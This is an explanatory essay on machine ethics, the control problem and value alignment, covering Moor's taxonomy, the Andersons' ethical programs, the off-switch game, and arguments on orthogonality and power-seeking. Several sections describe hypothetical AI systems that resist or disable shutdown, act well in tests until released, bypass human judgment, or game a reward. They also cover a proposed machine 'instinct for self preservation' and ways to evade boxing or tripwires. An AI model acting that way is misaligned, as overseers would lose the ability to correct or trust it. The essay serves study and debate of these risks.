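# The Control Problem and the Value Alignment Problem in Machine Ethics, and the Charge That They Concern Speculative Superintelligent Agents

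## What machine ethics studies

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave morally. It covers what a robot or program should do when its actions can help or hurt someone, which principles it should follow, and how an engineer could build those principles into working software. Two of its problems are now much better known than the field itself. The control problem is how people can stay in control of AI systems, and the value alignment problem is how to make what those systems pursue match what people value.

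Computer ethics, an older subject, deals with how people use computers. The ethics of AI is wider, and *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) divides it into two branches. The larger branch studies the conduct of people who design, sell and use AI, and has produced principles, technical standards and codes of practice. Machine ethics, the smaller branch, studies the behaviour of the machine.

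Researchers hope to build what they call artificial moral agents, which are machines that follow, learn or reason with moral considerations. Calling a machine an artificial moral agent does not imply that it is conscious or that it deserves blame when it does wrong.

### Four kinds of ethical machine

In his 2009 essay *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorts machines by how much of the moral reasoning they do themselves.

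An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have morally significant effects, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor gives the minor example of a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and the more serious one of robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the demand for child jockeys. An *implicit ethical agent* has moral considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples are a cockpit alarm that warns a pilot that the plane is too close to the ground and a cash machine that pays out the correct amount. The designers of these devices did the moral reasoning in advance, so the devices do none themselves.

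An *explicit ethical agent* works out for itself what it ought to do. It handles moral information about many kinds of situation and finds a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor had only fictional and hypothetical examples. Isaac Asimov's story robots consult three laws before they act, and an imagined relief coordinator might one day decide whom to help first after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina. A *full ethical agent* makes the same sort of judgments and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). The standard example is a normal adult human.

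In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allows that the step from implicit to explicit ethical agent may sometimes be a matter of degree. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* describes his scheme as almost canonical, but reports an objection from Beavers, who finds it too centred on human beings. Beavers would count anything that does the right thing as a moral agent, however it comes to do so, and would treat responsibility separately.

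Moor advised aiming for explicit agents, since full ones may never exist and implicit ones are too modest a goal. He cautioned that a machine's ability to make a decision doesn't mean it should be allowed to make it. A robot might be perfectly able to choose a woman's dinner, for example, but she would still be right to choose it herself. He also thought the most serious objection to the whole project was that computers lack common sense, which ethics constantly relies on.

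### A program that learned a rule from cases

The field's first symposium took place in 2005. The contents list from AAAI (2005), the main American association for AI research, gives a fair idea of the work at the time: a mobile robot run on utilitarian principles, Asimov's laws, statistics as a source of moral common sense, and the old dispute over whether moral thinking needs general principles or can go case by case.

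Two of the organisers were Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher. Their first program was JEREMY, named after Jeremy Bentham and described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006). It applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure. The user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person it affects, on a scale from 2 down to −2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two figures, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. A very likely mild pleasure (0.8 × 1) therefore counts for twice as much as an unlikely great one (0.2 × 2). Anderson and colleagues point out a problem with the theory itself, which is that it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five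 important ones.

So their next program, MEDETHEX, works with several duties at once. The team took the idea of a prima facie duty, one that people should satisfy unless a stronger duty overrides it, from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition, but the team wanted a procedure for resolving them. They looked for one in a single medical dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

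The choice involves three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score on each duty. On preventing harm, for example, an action scores +2 if it would probably prevent severe harm and −2 if it would probably let such harm happen. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the patient's decision scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of distorting pain or fear. Three levels of harm at stake, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases.

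The team gave the program four of the 18, each with the answer it took to be the consensus among ethicists. It made four counterexamples by swapping the two actions. A technique called inductive logic programming then searched for a set of conditions that held in every correct example and in no incorrect one.

One of the four cases concerns a man with incurable cancer who refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The ethicists' answer is to try again, and the scores are these:

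| Duty | Try again | Accept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Do good | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The learned rule uses only the last column. It prefers the first action to the second if the differences meet any one of four conditions:

- autonomy is at least 3;
- harm is at least −1, good at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
- harm is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2;
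- good is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

The cancer case meets the third condition, so the program recommends trying again. If the actions are swapped, the differences become −2, −2 and +2, which meet none of the four conditions.

If the same man understood his illness fully and still refused, accepting his refusal would score +2 on autonomy. The difference in favour of trying again would fall to −3, which meets none of the conditions. The difference in favour of accepting would be +3, which meets the first condition on its own, so the doctor should accept. In another training case of this form, a man refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, though it would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. The ethicists' answer is to respect his refusal.

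Under the rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any preventable harm or forfeit a large benefit. Anderson and colleagues report that the rule also covered the 14 cases they had held back. This result is real but small, because the first condition alone settles nine of the 18 cases, all those in which the patient decides freely. The person who answers the program's questions must still make the hardest judgment, which is whether the patient is deciding freely.

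Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, then put the rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, the greatest good that taking it could do, and how long the harm would take to occur and the good to be lost. The robot recalculates its duty scores as the hours pass. It issues a reminder once the rule favours reminding over leaving the patient alone, and it e-mails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle. In Moor's terms it is an explicit ethical agent, though only for medication reminders.

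### The case against building them

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that machine ethicists have never justified building artificial moral agents. They use the term in a fairly demanding sense, for a robot that reasons about moral situations without real-time human input and in ways that go beyond safety. They reject each of the published reasons for building one.

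A machine can work in life-and-death settings without taking on a moral role. The spread of robots into hospitals and armies therefore does not make moral machines inevitable, though their supposed inevitability is one reason given for building them. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, detects speech and breathing patterns associated with heart attacks, but the human operator still decides what to do. Similarly, a therapy dog can work in a care home without being expected to reason ethically.

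Another reason given for building artificial moral agents is to prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that ordinary safety features, such as guards on lawn mowers and sensors on lift doors, have always been enough. They argue that a machine designed to be safe should be called safe, because calling it "moral" encourages the public to believe that it cares about them. Some machine ethicists argue that complex robots will face situations no engineer could foresee. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that the solution is to restrict where those robots operate. AlphaGo's designers may not know what move it will make next, for example, but this doesn't matter because it can only play Go. They conclude that commercial development of artificial moral agents should stop until someone offers better reasons for it.

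Poulsen and colleagues, eight writers including both Andersons, answered the critique point by point, though they did not agree on everything. Alan Winfield, one of the eight, studies such machines as a scientific question and doubts that using them in the real world is wise. The Andersons reject the claim about inevitability as their critics state it, and would keep a human in charge wherever the ethics is unsettled. They do think it inevitable that autonomous machines will act in ways that matter morally, so somebody will need to do machine ethics. They want the blame to fall on the designers and builders. Ben Byford, another of the eight, adds that in some settings, such as a driverless car, people cannot react fast enough to make the decision themselves.

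The two sides, then, are closer on inevitability than they first appear. They still differ over whether guards and restricted settings are enough. These are plainly enough for a Go program, but it is harder to say what the guard would be for a care robot moving around a building with people who want incompatible things.

### Superintelligence enters the field

That dispute does not depend on machines more intelligent than people. An earlier criticism of machine ethics, that the field was preparing for machines that were too weak, did depend on them.

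The worry is older than machine ethics. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine, more intelligent than the smartest human, and an "intelligence explosion" in which such machines design ever better successors. The usual word today is superintelligence, which *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) defines, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field".

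Shulman and colleagues argue that machine ethicists make four assumptions: people design the machine, and it cannot redesign itself; people remain more powerful than it is, so they can give it reasons to cooperate; they can test it in conditions close to those in which it will work; and development goes in small steps, with plenty of chances to supervise. All four hold for the medication robot, but none need hold for a superintelligence, which might be able to force its preferences on everyone and might turn catastrophic after passing every early test. Shulman and colleagues infer that such a machine would need goals that fully reflect human values, because rules written for familiar situations would fail in unfamiliar ones. They grant that the usual assumptions fit the near future well, but they argue for starting early because the consequences would be so large that even a low probability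 justifies the work.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, apply the same worry to moral theories. They imagine a "Golem Genie" that will enforce, literally and forever, whatever moral theory someone gives it. A genie told to maximise pleasure would fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating its most pleasurable moment. A similarly powerful machine told to minimise human suffering would painlessly kill everyone. If it were told to satisfy human desires, the easiest method may be to rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground.

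The first of these theories is the one JEREMY uses. When JEREMY applies it to an awkward case, it displays bad advice that the user can ignore, whereas the genie's victims cannot ignore what the genie does. But this contrast depends on two properties that Muehlhauser and Helm give the genie, superpower and literalness. A sceptic can resist it without defending any moral theory, simply by doubting that a real machine would combine the two.

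All five of these writers worked at or visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI. They brought much higher stakes into machine ethics than a missed dose of medicine. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of what its future could have held. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already in use cause or make worse, such as a hiring program that marks down women, a benefits system that wrongly cuts off a family, or a firm that exploits the workers who label its data.

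Critics object that the control problem and the value alignment problem, as usually stated, concern a superintelligent agent that does not exist and may never exist. They add that worrying about such an agent draws attention and money away from the people existing systems already harm.

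## How the control problem and the value alignment problem are defined

Whether the charge of speculation is fair depends partly on whose definitions one uses. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, defines the control problem in two ways. The narrow problem is how people can remain in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent. The wide problem, which Müller notes is sometimes called value alignment, is how to make sure that an AI system turns out well by human judgment.

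Only the narrow definition mentions superintelligence. A hiring program that marks down women fits the wide definition but not the narrow one, because nobody thinks such a program is superintelligent. The critics' description is therefore true of the narrow control problem but, if one takes the wording literally, false of the wide one.

A broad definition can mislead, however, because a writer may still draw all the examples from machines that nobody has built. Müller introduces both definitions in a section about the "singularity", the supposed point after which self-improving AI escapes human control. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), which offers a structural definition based on delegation, observes that discussion of alignment grew out of theoretical worries about highly capable, hypothetical systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia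 of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* uses "alignment" differently, as another name for technical AI safety, a subject close to the ethics of AI but distinct from it.

### Limiting a system's abilities or shaping its goals

Much of the thinking about the narrow problem goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests may differ from the principal's. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, Bostrom divides the control problem into two principal-agent problems. The sponsor of an AI project must get the developers to do what the sponsor wants, which is hard but familiar. The developers must then get the AI to do what they want, which is new. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), part of a blog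 series on the book, uses "control problem" only for the second, as do most later writers.

Bostrom sorts the possible solutions into two groups. The first, capability control, limits what the system can do. Developers might "box" the system by cutting its contact with the outside world, or stunt it by restricting its information. They might also set tripwires, which are hidden tests that shut the system down if it crosses a set limit, or arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Each method has drawbacks. For example, a boxed system has to interact with somebody to be useful, and a very intelligent system might infer a great deal from the little information it gets.

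Motivation selection shapes the goals that the system pursues. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four varieties. In direct specification, developers write down the goals or rules, as the Andersons' team did when it put Bentham's theory into JEREMY. Domesticity means giving the system modest ambitions. Indirect normativity means giving it a procedure for working out the right goals. Augmentation means starting with a system whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains that Bostrom thinks developers must have either capability control or motivation selection in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could have a decisive advantage over them.

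*Superintelligence 13* suggests that capability control mostly delays the problem, since a less careful developer may soon build an unrestricted rival. It also reports doubts about the whole exercise. Brian Clegg, in an otherwise favourable review, thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to cutting the power, at the power station if necessary. The writer Kevin Kelly expected engineers simply to reprogram any system whose decisions people disliked. The economist Robin Hanson thinks the emphasis on values is wrong. He argues that people trust their neighbours because the same institutions keep the peace among all of them, so they don't need to check that their neighbours share their values. He would put more effort into fitting AI systems into such institutions.

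Hanson assumes there will be many machines of roughly comparable power, so his argument applies poorly to the case Bostrom has in mind, a single system that no institution can restrain. It is much more persuasive for the systems that firms and governments use now.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell would build control into the machine's goal. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) summarises the three principles proposed in Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences about how life should go, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In Bostrom's terms this is a form of motivation selection, but Russell hopes it will also provide control, because a machine that is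 uncertain about people's preferences has a reason to let people correct it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, had already presented that reasoning in a small mathematical model. It begins with a remark by Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. But a machine cannot achieve its goal while it is off (in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"), so a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from turning it off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

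The game has two players, a robot and a human, and the robot moves first. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to benefit the human, but it has only probabilities for how much the proposed action would benefit her.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that she can tell which. Being off is worth 0. The robot's choices then look like this:

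| Choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human stops the action in exactly the cases where it would hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the human always judges correctly, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases (here 0.6 × 10 = 6), which the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the expected harm from the bad cases (0.4 × 20 = 8), which it would suffer by acting at once. This advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both outcomes. The result is related to a familiar theorem in decision theory, that free information never has negative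 expected value.

The advantage disappears if the robot is certain of its action's value. If it is sure the action is worth +10, it expects 10 from acting and 10 from waiting, so any chance of human error makes acting the better choice. The advantage also disappears if the robot treats being switched off as a random event, like lightning. If it expects a random shutdown half the time, waiting is worth −1, and it would do better to switch itself off.

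Real people make mistakes, of course. Suppose the human errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so the value of waiting is

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

This falls below 0 once *e* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%, and the robot then does better to switch itself off than to consult her.

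The 43% allowance for human error depends on how unsure the robot is about the action. If the action is good with probability 0.95, and everything else stays the same, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. The robot then does better to bypass the human if she errs more than about 9.5% of the time, so a confident robot will keep its off switch only if the human is very reliable.

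Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error a little differently. In their model, the human errs mainly when little is at stake, and a parameter, *β*, sets how erratic she is. She allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)). With *β* = 10, she would allow the good action in the first example about 73% of the time and the bad one about 12% of the time, which makes waiting worth roughly 3.4. They also describe a case where deferring would plainly be wrong, in which a driverless car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor.

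A designer also cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, a robot that is less certain than the evidence warrants defers to the human more readily but is less useful to them, and the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### What the game takes for granted

The model covers one decision and one person, and it assumes that she acts at least roughly according to consistent preferences. It also assumes that her choice at the switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if the robot could learn about her preferences in some other way, it might do best to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, on the grounds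 that the original paper's assumptions about both are typically unrealistic.

The game's largest assumption is that the robot already has the human's benefit as its objective and lacks only the details. This treats a good part of the alignment problem as already solved, and the game shows that some control follows. The game gives no method for building a machine with that objective, and a machine whose only objective was a high score would have no such reason to wait.

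Several of the lessons apply to ordinary software, since the arithmetic does not depend on how intelligent the robot is. For example, a program that reads X-rays might refer doubtful ones to a radiologist. If the program is overconfident, it will decide cases itself that it ought to refer. If the radiologist is exhausted and approves everything, referring cases achieves little. Of the robot's three choices, only bypassing the human requires unusual abilities, and even then the machine only needs to be able to disable a switch, which is much easier than outperforming people at practically everything.

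### Which values, and whose

Russell's first principle makes human preferences the target. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) treats the choice of target as a separate question. It divides value alignment into a technical part, which is how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it should, and a normative part, which is what values, if any, people ought to encode.

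Gabriel's example of a technical failure comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Researchers trained a program to maximise its score, and it learned to go in circles collecting points without finishing the race. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the researchers wanted. Gabriel thinks more powerful systems raise extra difficulties, such as how people could evaluate work beyond their own abilities, but the CoastRunners example is enough to show the basic one.

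On the normative side, Gabriel distinguishes several things an assistant could be aligned with, which people often conflate. Suppose a man who is trying to give up smoking tells a household assistant to order "the usual" from the shop, which includes cigarettes. An assistant aligned with his *instructions* orders them. One aligned with his *intentions* leaves them out if he was only thinking of food. His *revealed preferences*, the ones shown by his past purchases, favour ordering them. His *ideal preferences*, the ones he would have if he were well informed and thinking clearly, probably don't, and neither do his *interests*. An assistant aligned with moral *values* would also have to consider whether it has the right to overrule him.

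In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), the target of alignment is "what a human wants", and the paper describes Gabriel as leaning towards the values of society, or people's beliefs about them. Gabriel himself recommends a set of principles that combines the various targets. Since people disagree deeply about morality, he thinks the task is to find principles they could accept as fair, rather than the one true moral theory. He also distinguishes the minimalist aim of tying AI to some plausible set of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes from the maximalist aim of finding the best set of values for a whole society or the world.

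Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical part of the problem first and load in the values later. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward over time. This closely resembles the utilitarian rule that JEREMY follows, so utilitarian values should be fairly easy to load. Rights are harder to load because a right forbids certain treatment of a person however much others would gain, and it is difficult to guarantee that a system built to maximise a total will respect such a limit. Engineers may therefore already be narrowing the choice of values when they pick a training method.

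Gabriel also considers whether a machine could learn its values from people, so that nobody has to write them down. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers the reward that would explain someone's behaviour. But somebody must still decide whose behaviour to use, and whether to include people who behave badly. Because people can be wrong about what they ought to do, even a perfect record of their behaviour would not show which values the machine should learn. This is a serious difficulty for Russell's third principle, which makes behaviour the ultimate evidence.

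Despite these doubts, the division is widespread, according to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the literature. The review criticizes the division for obscuring how the two parts affect each other, and work on alignment for concentrating on the technical part. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, add that most technical discussion assumes one person and one machine. The off-switch game, for example, makes this assumption, so it cannot represent two people who disagree about whether to press the switch.

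### Control without alignment, and alignment without control

The standard accounts differ on which problem contains the other. For Bostrom, giving a system the right goals is one way of solving the control problem. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) instead treats loss of control as a kind of misalignment, to the extent that people value being in control.

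A driverless car shows why it is worth separating the control problem from the value alignment problem. Suppose its designers trained it to make journeys as short as possible, so it races past schools, but it stops whenever the adult passenger presses a button. The passenger controls the car, but it is misaligned. A different car that takes a toddler to preschool just as the parents would wish, but that nobody can stop on the way, is aligned but not controlled.

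If the parents would like to be able to stop the second car, then in a sense it isn't fully aligned with their values, but adding that wish to the car's goals would not give them a brake. The passenger in the first car can limit the damage from a design mistake if she notices it in time, whereas the parents depend entirely on the designers having got everything right.

This is the ordinary reason for wanting both control and value alignment, and it applies to any machine that can do harm. It also shows the limits of each. An off switch gives no protection against a fault that nobody notices. For example, the owner of a biased hiring program could turn it off at any time but usually doesn't notice the bias, and so sees no reason to.

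### Three kinds of moral machine

Arvan argues that there is no single control problem or alignment problem, because the difficulty depends on what sort of moral machine people build. He begins with Moor's four kinds. For a cash machine or a cockpit alarm, control and alignment amount to reliability and protection from tampering. Driverless cars and autonomous weapons raise harder questions, but Arvan thinks researchers understand at least their outlines. His own argument concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. He sees three ways of making such a machine moral, each with a different problem.

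The first is an *inhuman* machine, which follows or learns moral rules without understanding them in anything like the way humans do. Arvan puts Russell's proposal in this class. People start wars and also struggle to prevent them, so a machine that infers preferences from behaviour would get contradictory instructions. Russell suggests having the machine ignore any preference for other people's suffering. Arvan asks how the machine would recognise such a preference. If programmers define suffering as visible distress, the machine might free every prisoner and stop parents from sending a misbehaving child to its room. If they tell it to minimise suffering overall, it might conclude that people would suffer less as slaves.

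Training the machine on human judgments might teach it the difference between justified and unjustified suffering. But a machine that behaves well in a test may not behave well outside it, and one that could do little for people from inside the test would have a reason to behave well until they released it. Arvan also cites an experiment by De Brigard, who asked students to imagine that their lives were a simulation and that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison. Only 13% said they would choose to return to reality. A machine that relied on such answers might conclude that people would prefer a pleasant simulation to the world they have.

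The second is a *better-human* machine, which reasons somewhat as people do but without their selfishness, weakness of will and poor logic. The danger is that it would overcorrect for these faults. Some of history's worst acts came from people who were too devoted to a moral ideal, and a machine free of all partiality might be willing to sacrifice millions for the greater good. People also disagree about how impartial a good person should be, so they would disagree about whether such a machine was saintly or fanatical.

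The third is a *human-like* machine, whose moral psychology is much like ours. It would presumably inherit human temptations, perhaps along with far greater powers. It might also be conscious, in which case it would plausibly be a person with rights. A kill switch would protect human beings, but give them the power of life and death over a person who had no such power over them. Arvan's New Control Problem is to ensure that neither side dominates the other. Following Hume and Rawls, he thinks justice is feasible only between parties of roughly equal power, and he doubts that people and such machines would be equal for long. Nyholm (2023), in *A new control problem?*, uses the same phrase for the question of when complete control over robots and AI is clearly good.

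The first part of this argument faces a fairly strong objection. Arvan's inhuman machine does terrible things because it settles on an interpretation of human preferences and acts on it. But Russell's second principle requires the machine to remain uncertain about those preferences, and people's resistance to enslavement is very good evidence that it has misunderstood them. Arvan lists the uncertainty when he summarises Russell, but his examples barely take it into account.

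The off-switch game shows how far this objection holds. A machine that is properly uncertain will stop when people protest. A machine that is 95% confident, and estimates that people misjudge their own good more than about one time in ten, will carry on. So Arvan's scenario requires a machine that is overconfident or has a low estimate of human judgment. Neither is far-fetched, but the danger then comes from those faults, and an inhuman way of reasoning is not enough to produce it. For example, the Andersons' medication robot understands nothing, but the worst it can do is send too many or too few reminders.

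Arvan could fairly answer that a reminder robot is harmless because its job is narrow, and that his subject is machines with general abilities. He also concedes that his arguments don't prove that inhuman machines are uncontrollable. He has shown that each of three ways to make a general intelligence moral faces an unsolved problem. This result is useful, but it gives little guidance about machines with limited jobs and powers, for which there are other safeguards.

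### A machine with good character

In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) are much more hopeful. They draw on Aristotle's virtue ethics, in which right action comes from good character, and people acquire good character through practice and by imitating those who already have it. They think virtue ethics and machine learning are a natural match because both depend on learning from experience.

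Berberich and Diepold propose to solve the value alignment problem by having machines learn from moral exemplars. A machine would use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an admirable person's goals, then learn to pursue the same goals. The lives of saints and heroes offer too few examples, from situations too unlike modern ones, so they suggest recording how large numbers of ordinary people handle a standard set of situations. They expect the participants to behave better than usual because the participants would know they were being recorded.

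One proposed answer to the control problem is temperance, the virtue of not wanting more than is appropriate. A temperate machine would have no desire for limitless self-improvement, so it would never become the insatiable superintelligence that people fear. A machine might want to rewrite its own code to remove a restraint added as an extra layer of software, but a temperate machine would not want to remove its temperance, because that would be part of its character.

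The proposal is attractive, but it assumes that developers can complete the hardest step, which is making sure that their machine is temperate. If they could, they would have much less to worry about. The control problem is largely about what to do when they can't be sure, and Arvan's point about good behaviour in tests applies to virtues as much as to rules. A settled character is also an advantage only if it is the right one, because a machine that had learned a slightly wrong version of temperance would be just as resistant to changing it. The choice of exemplars again raises Gabriel's question about whose behaviour to learn from. Berberich and Diepold suggest that each culture might choose its own exemplars democratically, but this is a political answer, and it leaves the minority with machines modelled on people it didn't choose.

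Berberich and Diepold's account of courage causes a further difficulty. They say a courageous machine would accept being switched off when necessary, as a brave person accepts a noble death, but might resist if the reason seemed arbitrary. If a child told it on a whim to shut down for good, it would ask for a justification. They see some value in this "balanced instinct for self preservation", and in the child's case they are probably right, for the same reason that the toddler in the car should have no off switch. But the machine would also judge which reasons are arbitrary, and an adult who has noticed a fault in its judgment may be unable to convince it.

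## What the picture of a superintelligent agent assumes

If a medication robot refused to switch off, somebody could take out its battery. The fear about a superintelligent agent is that nobody could. The reasoning behind this fear has several steps, and writers seldom set them all out in one place. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that even Bostrom never formulates the argument carefully and flags most of his claims as speculative. A fairly full version has six premises:

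1. People can build a system that is far more capable than they are in virtually every domain.
2. The system will have goals of its own and will keep them.
3. Those goals could be almost anything, however intelligent the system is. This is the orthogonality thesis.
4. Most goals would give the system a reason to acquire resources and keep itself running. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
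5. The system may improve itself very quickly.
6. Once it is more powerful than people, they will be unable to correct a mistake in its goals.

If all six are true, a project that gets the goals wrong could cost people their control of the future, or their lives.

The psychologist Steven Pinker complains that people who worry about AI start with a couple of assumptions and keep "throwing in one dubious assumption after another" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). The arithmetic partly supports him. Someone who thinks each of the six premises is 80% likely, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all are true at about 26%. But that would still be an alarming probability for a catastrophe, and the premises aren't independent, since a machine that improved very quickly would also be harder to correct.

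### What each problem can do without

The narrow control problem concerns a superintelligent system by definition, so it assumes that people can build one. It also assumes that the system would keep its goals and have a reason to stay switched on, because even a superintelligent machine would be easy to control if it stopped whenever someone told it to. It doesn't require rapid improvement, because if a machine took fifty years to reach its full abilities, people would have longer to prepare but would face the same problem. It also doesn't require that a system could have almost any goal, since a single bad one is enough. The claim that mistakes would be permanent explains why people couldn't simply deal with the problem when it arose.

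The value alignment problem assumes only that what a system maximises could differ from what people want, which is a far weaker claim than orthogonality. The CoastRunners program, which went in circles collecting points, had this problem without being superintelligent. It had no use for resources outside the game, and its researchers could correct the mistake by changing the score. Doubts about a machine's supposed drive to survive therefore bear on how bad misalignment could get, but they don't make biased hiring software any less of a problem.

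### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. That goal could even be counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) illustrates the idea with chess computers, which differ in ability but all have the same goal.

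*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects to arguing that something is possible in principle and then relying on the claim that it is likely. Bostrom gives good reasons to think that an artificial mind need not care about loyalty or reputation, as a member of a social species might, but they don't show that such a mind probably won't care.

Gallow mentions a more basic doubt, that a machine might play chess, write e-mails and direct air traffic without wanting anything, but he sets it aside for the sake of argument. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses a model by Eric Drexler in which superintelligence consists of many narrow systems, each with its own task, rather than a general agent. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, adds that having a goal is different from being set on overcoming every obstacle to it. In his view, a machine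 sent to fetch coffee would resist being switched off only if somebody had also told it to overcome obstacles.

However, training can supply what Bruiger thinks is missing. In reinforcement learning, if getting round an obstacle raises the reward, training will strengthen that behaviour even if nobody asked for it. Drexler's alternative depends on what people choose to build, and a firm that wants a machine to run a long project may well prefer one agent to a hundred separate services. Still, Drexler and Bruiger are right that agency is an extra assumption, because a system could exceed human performance in every domain without pursuing any goal from one task to the next.

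### Why most goals might favour staying on

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some things would help an agent with a wide range of final goals. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping its present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead illustrates why survival might belong on the list.

In a simple example, a machine must choose between switching itself off for good and staying on. If it stays on, it can settle permanently in room A, room B or room C. Its goal assigns a reward to each of these four end states, and it is designed to maximize only its long-run average reward, so it heads for the end state with the highest reward. If the rewards are 10, 6, 3 and 0, there are 24 ways to distribute them among the four end states. The machine switches itself off in the six where being off gets the 10,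 and stays on in the other 18, where one of the rooms does. If someone picks a distribution at random, there is a three in four chance that the machine will stay on, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves general theorems of this kind using Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. The proof works by swapping rewards. If a distribution of rewards makes being off the best outcome, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for room A makes room A the best outcome instead. Every goal that favours switching off therefore has a partner that favours staying on. The goals that favour rooms B and C also favour staying on, so more goals favour staying on than switching off.

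Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of end states. For most goals, it is therefore better not to die straight away, even though most goals have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

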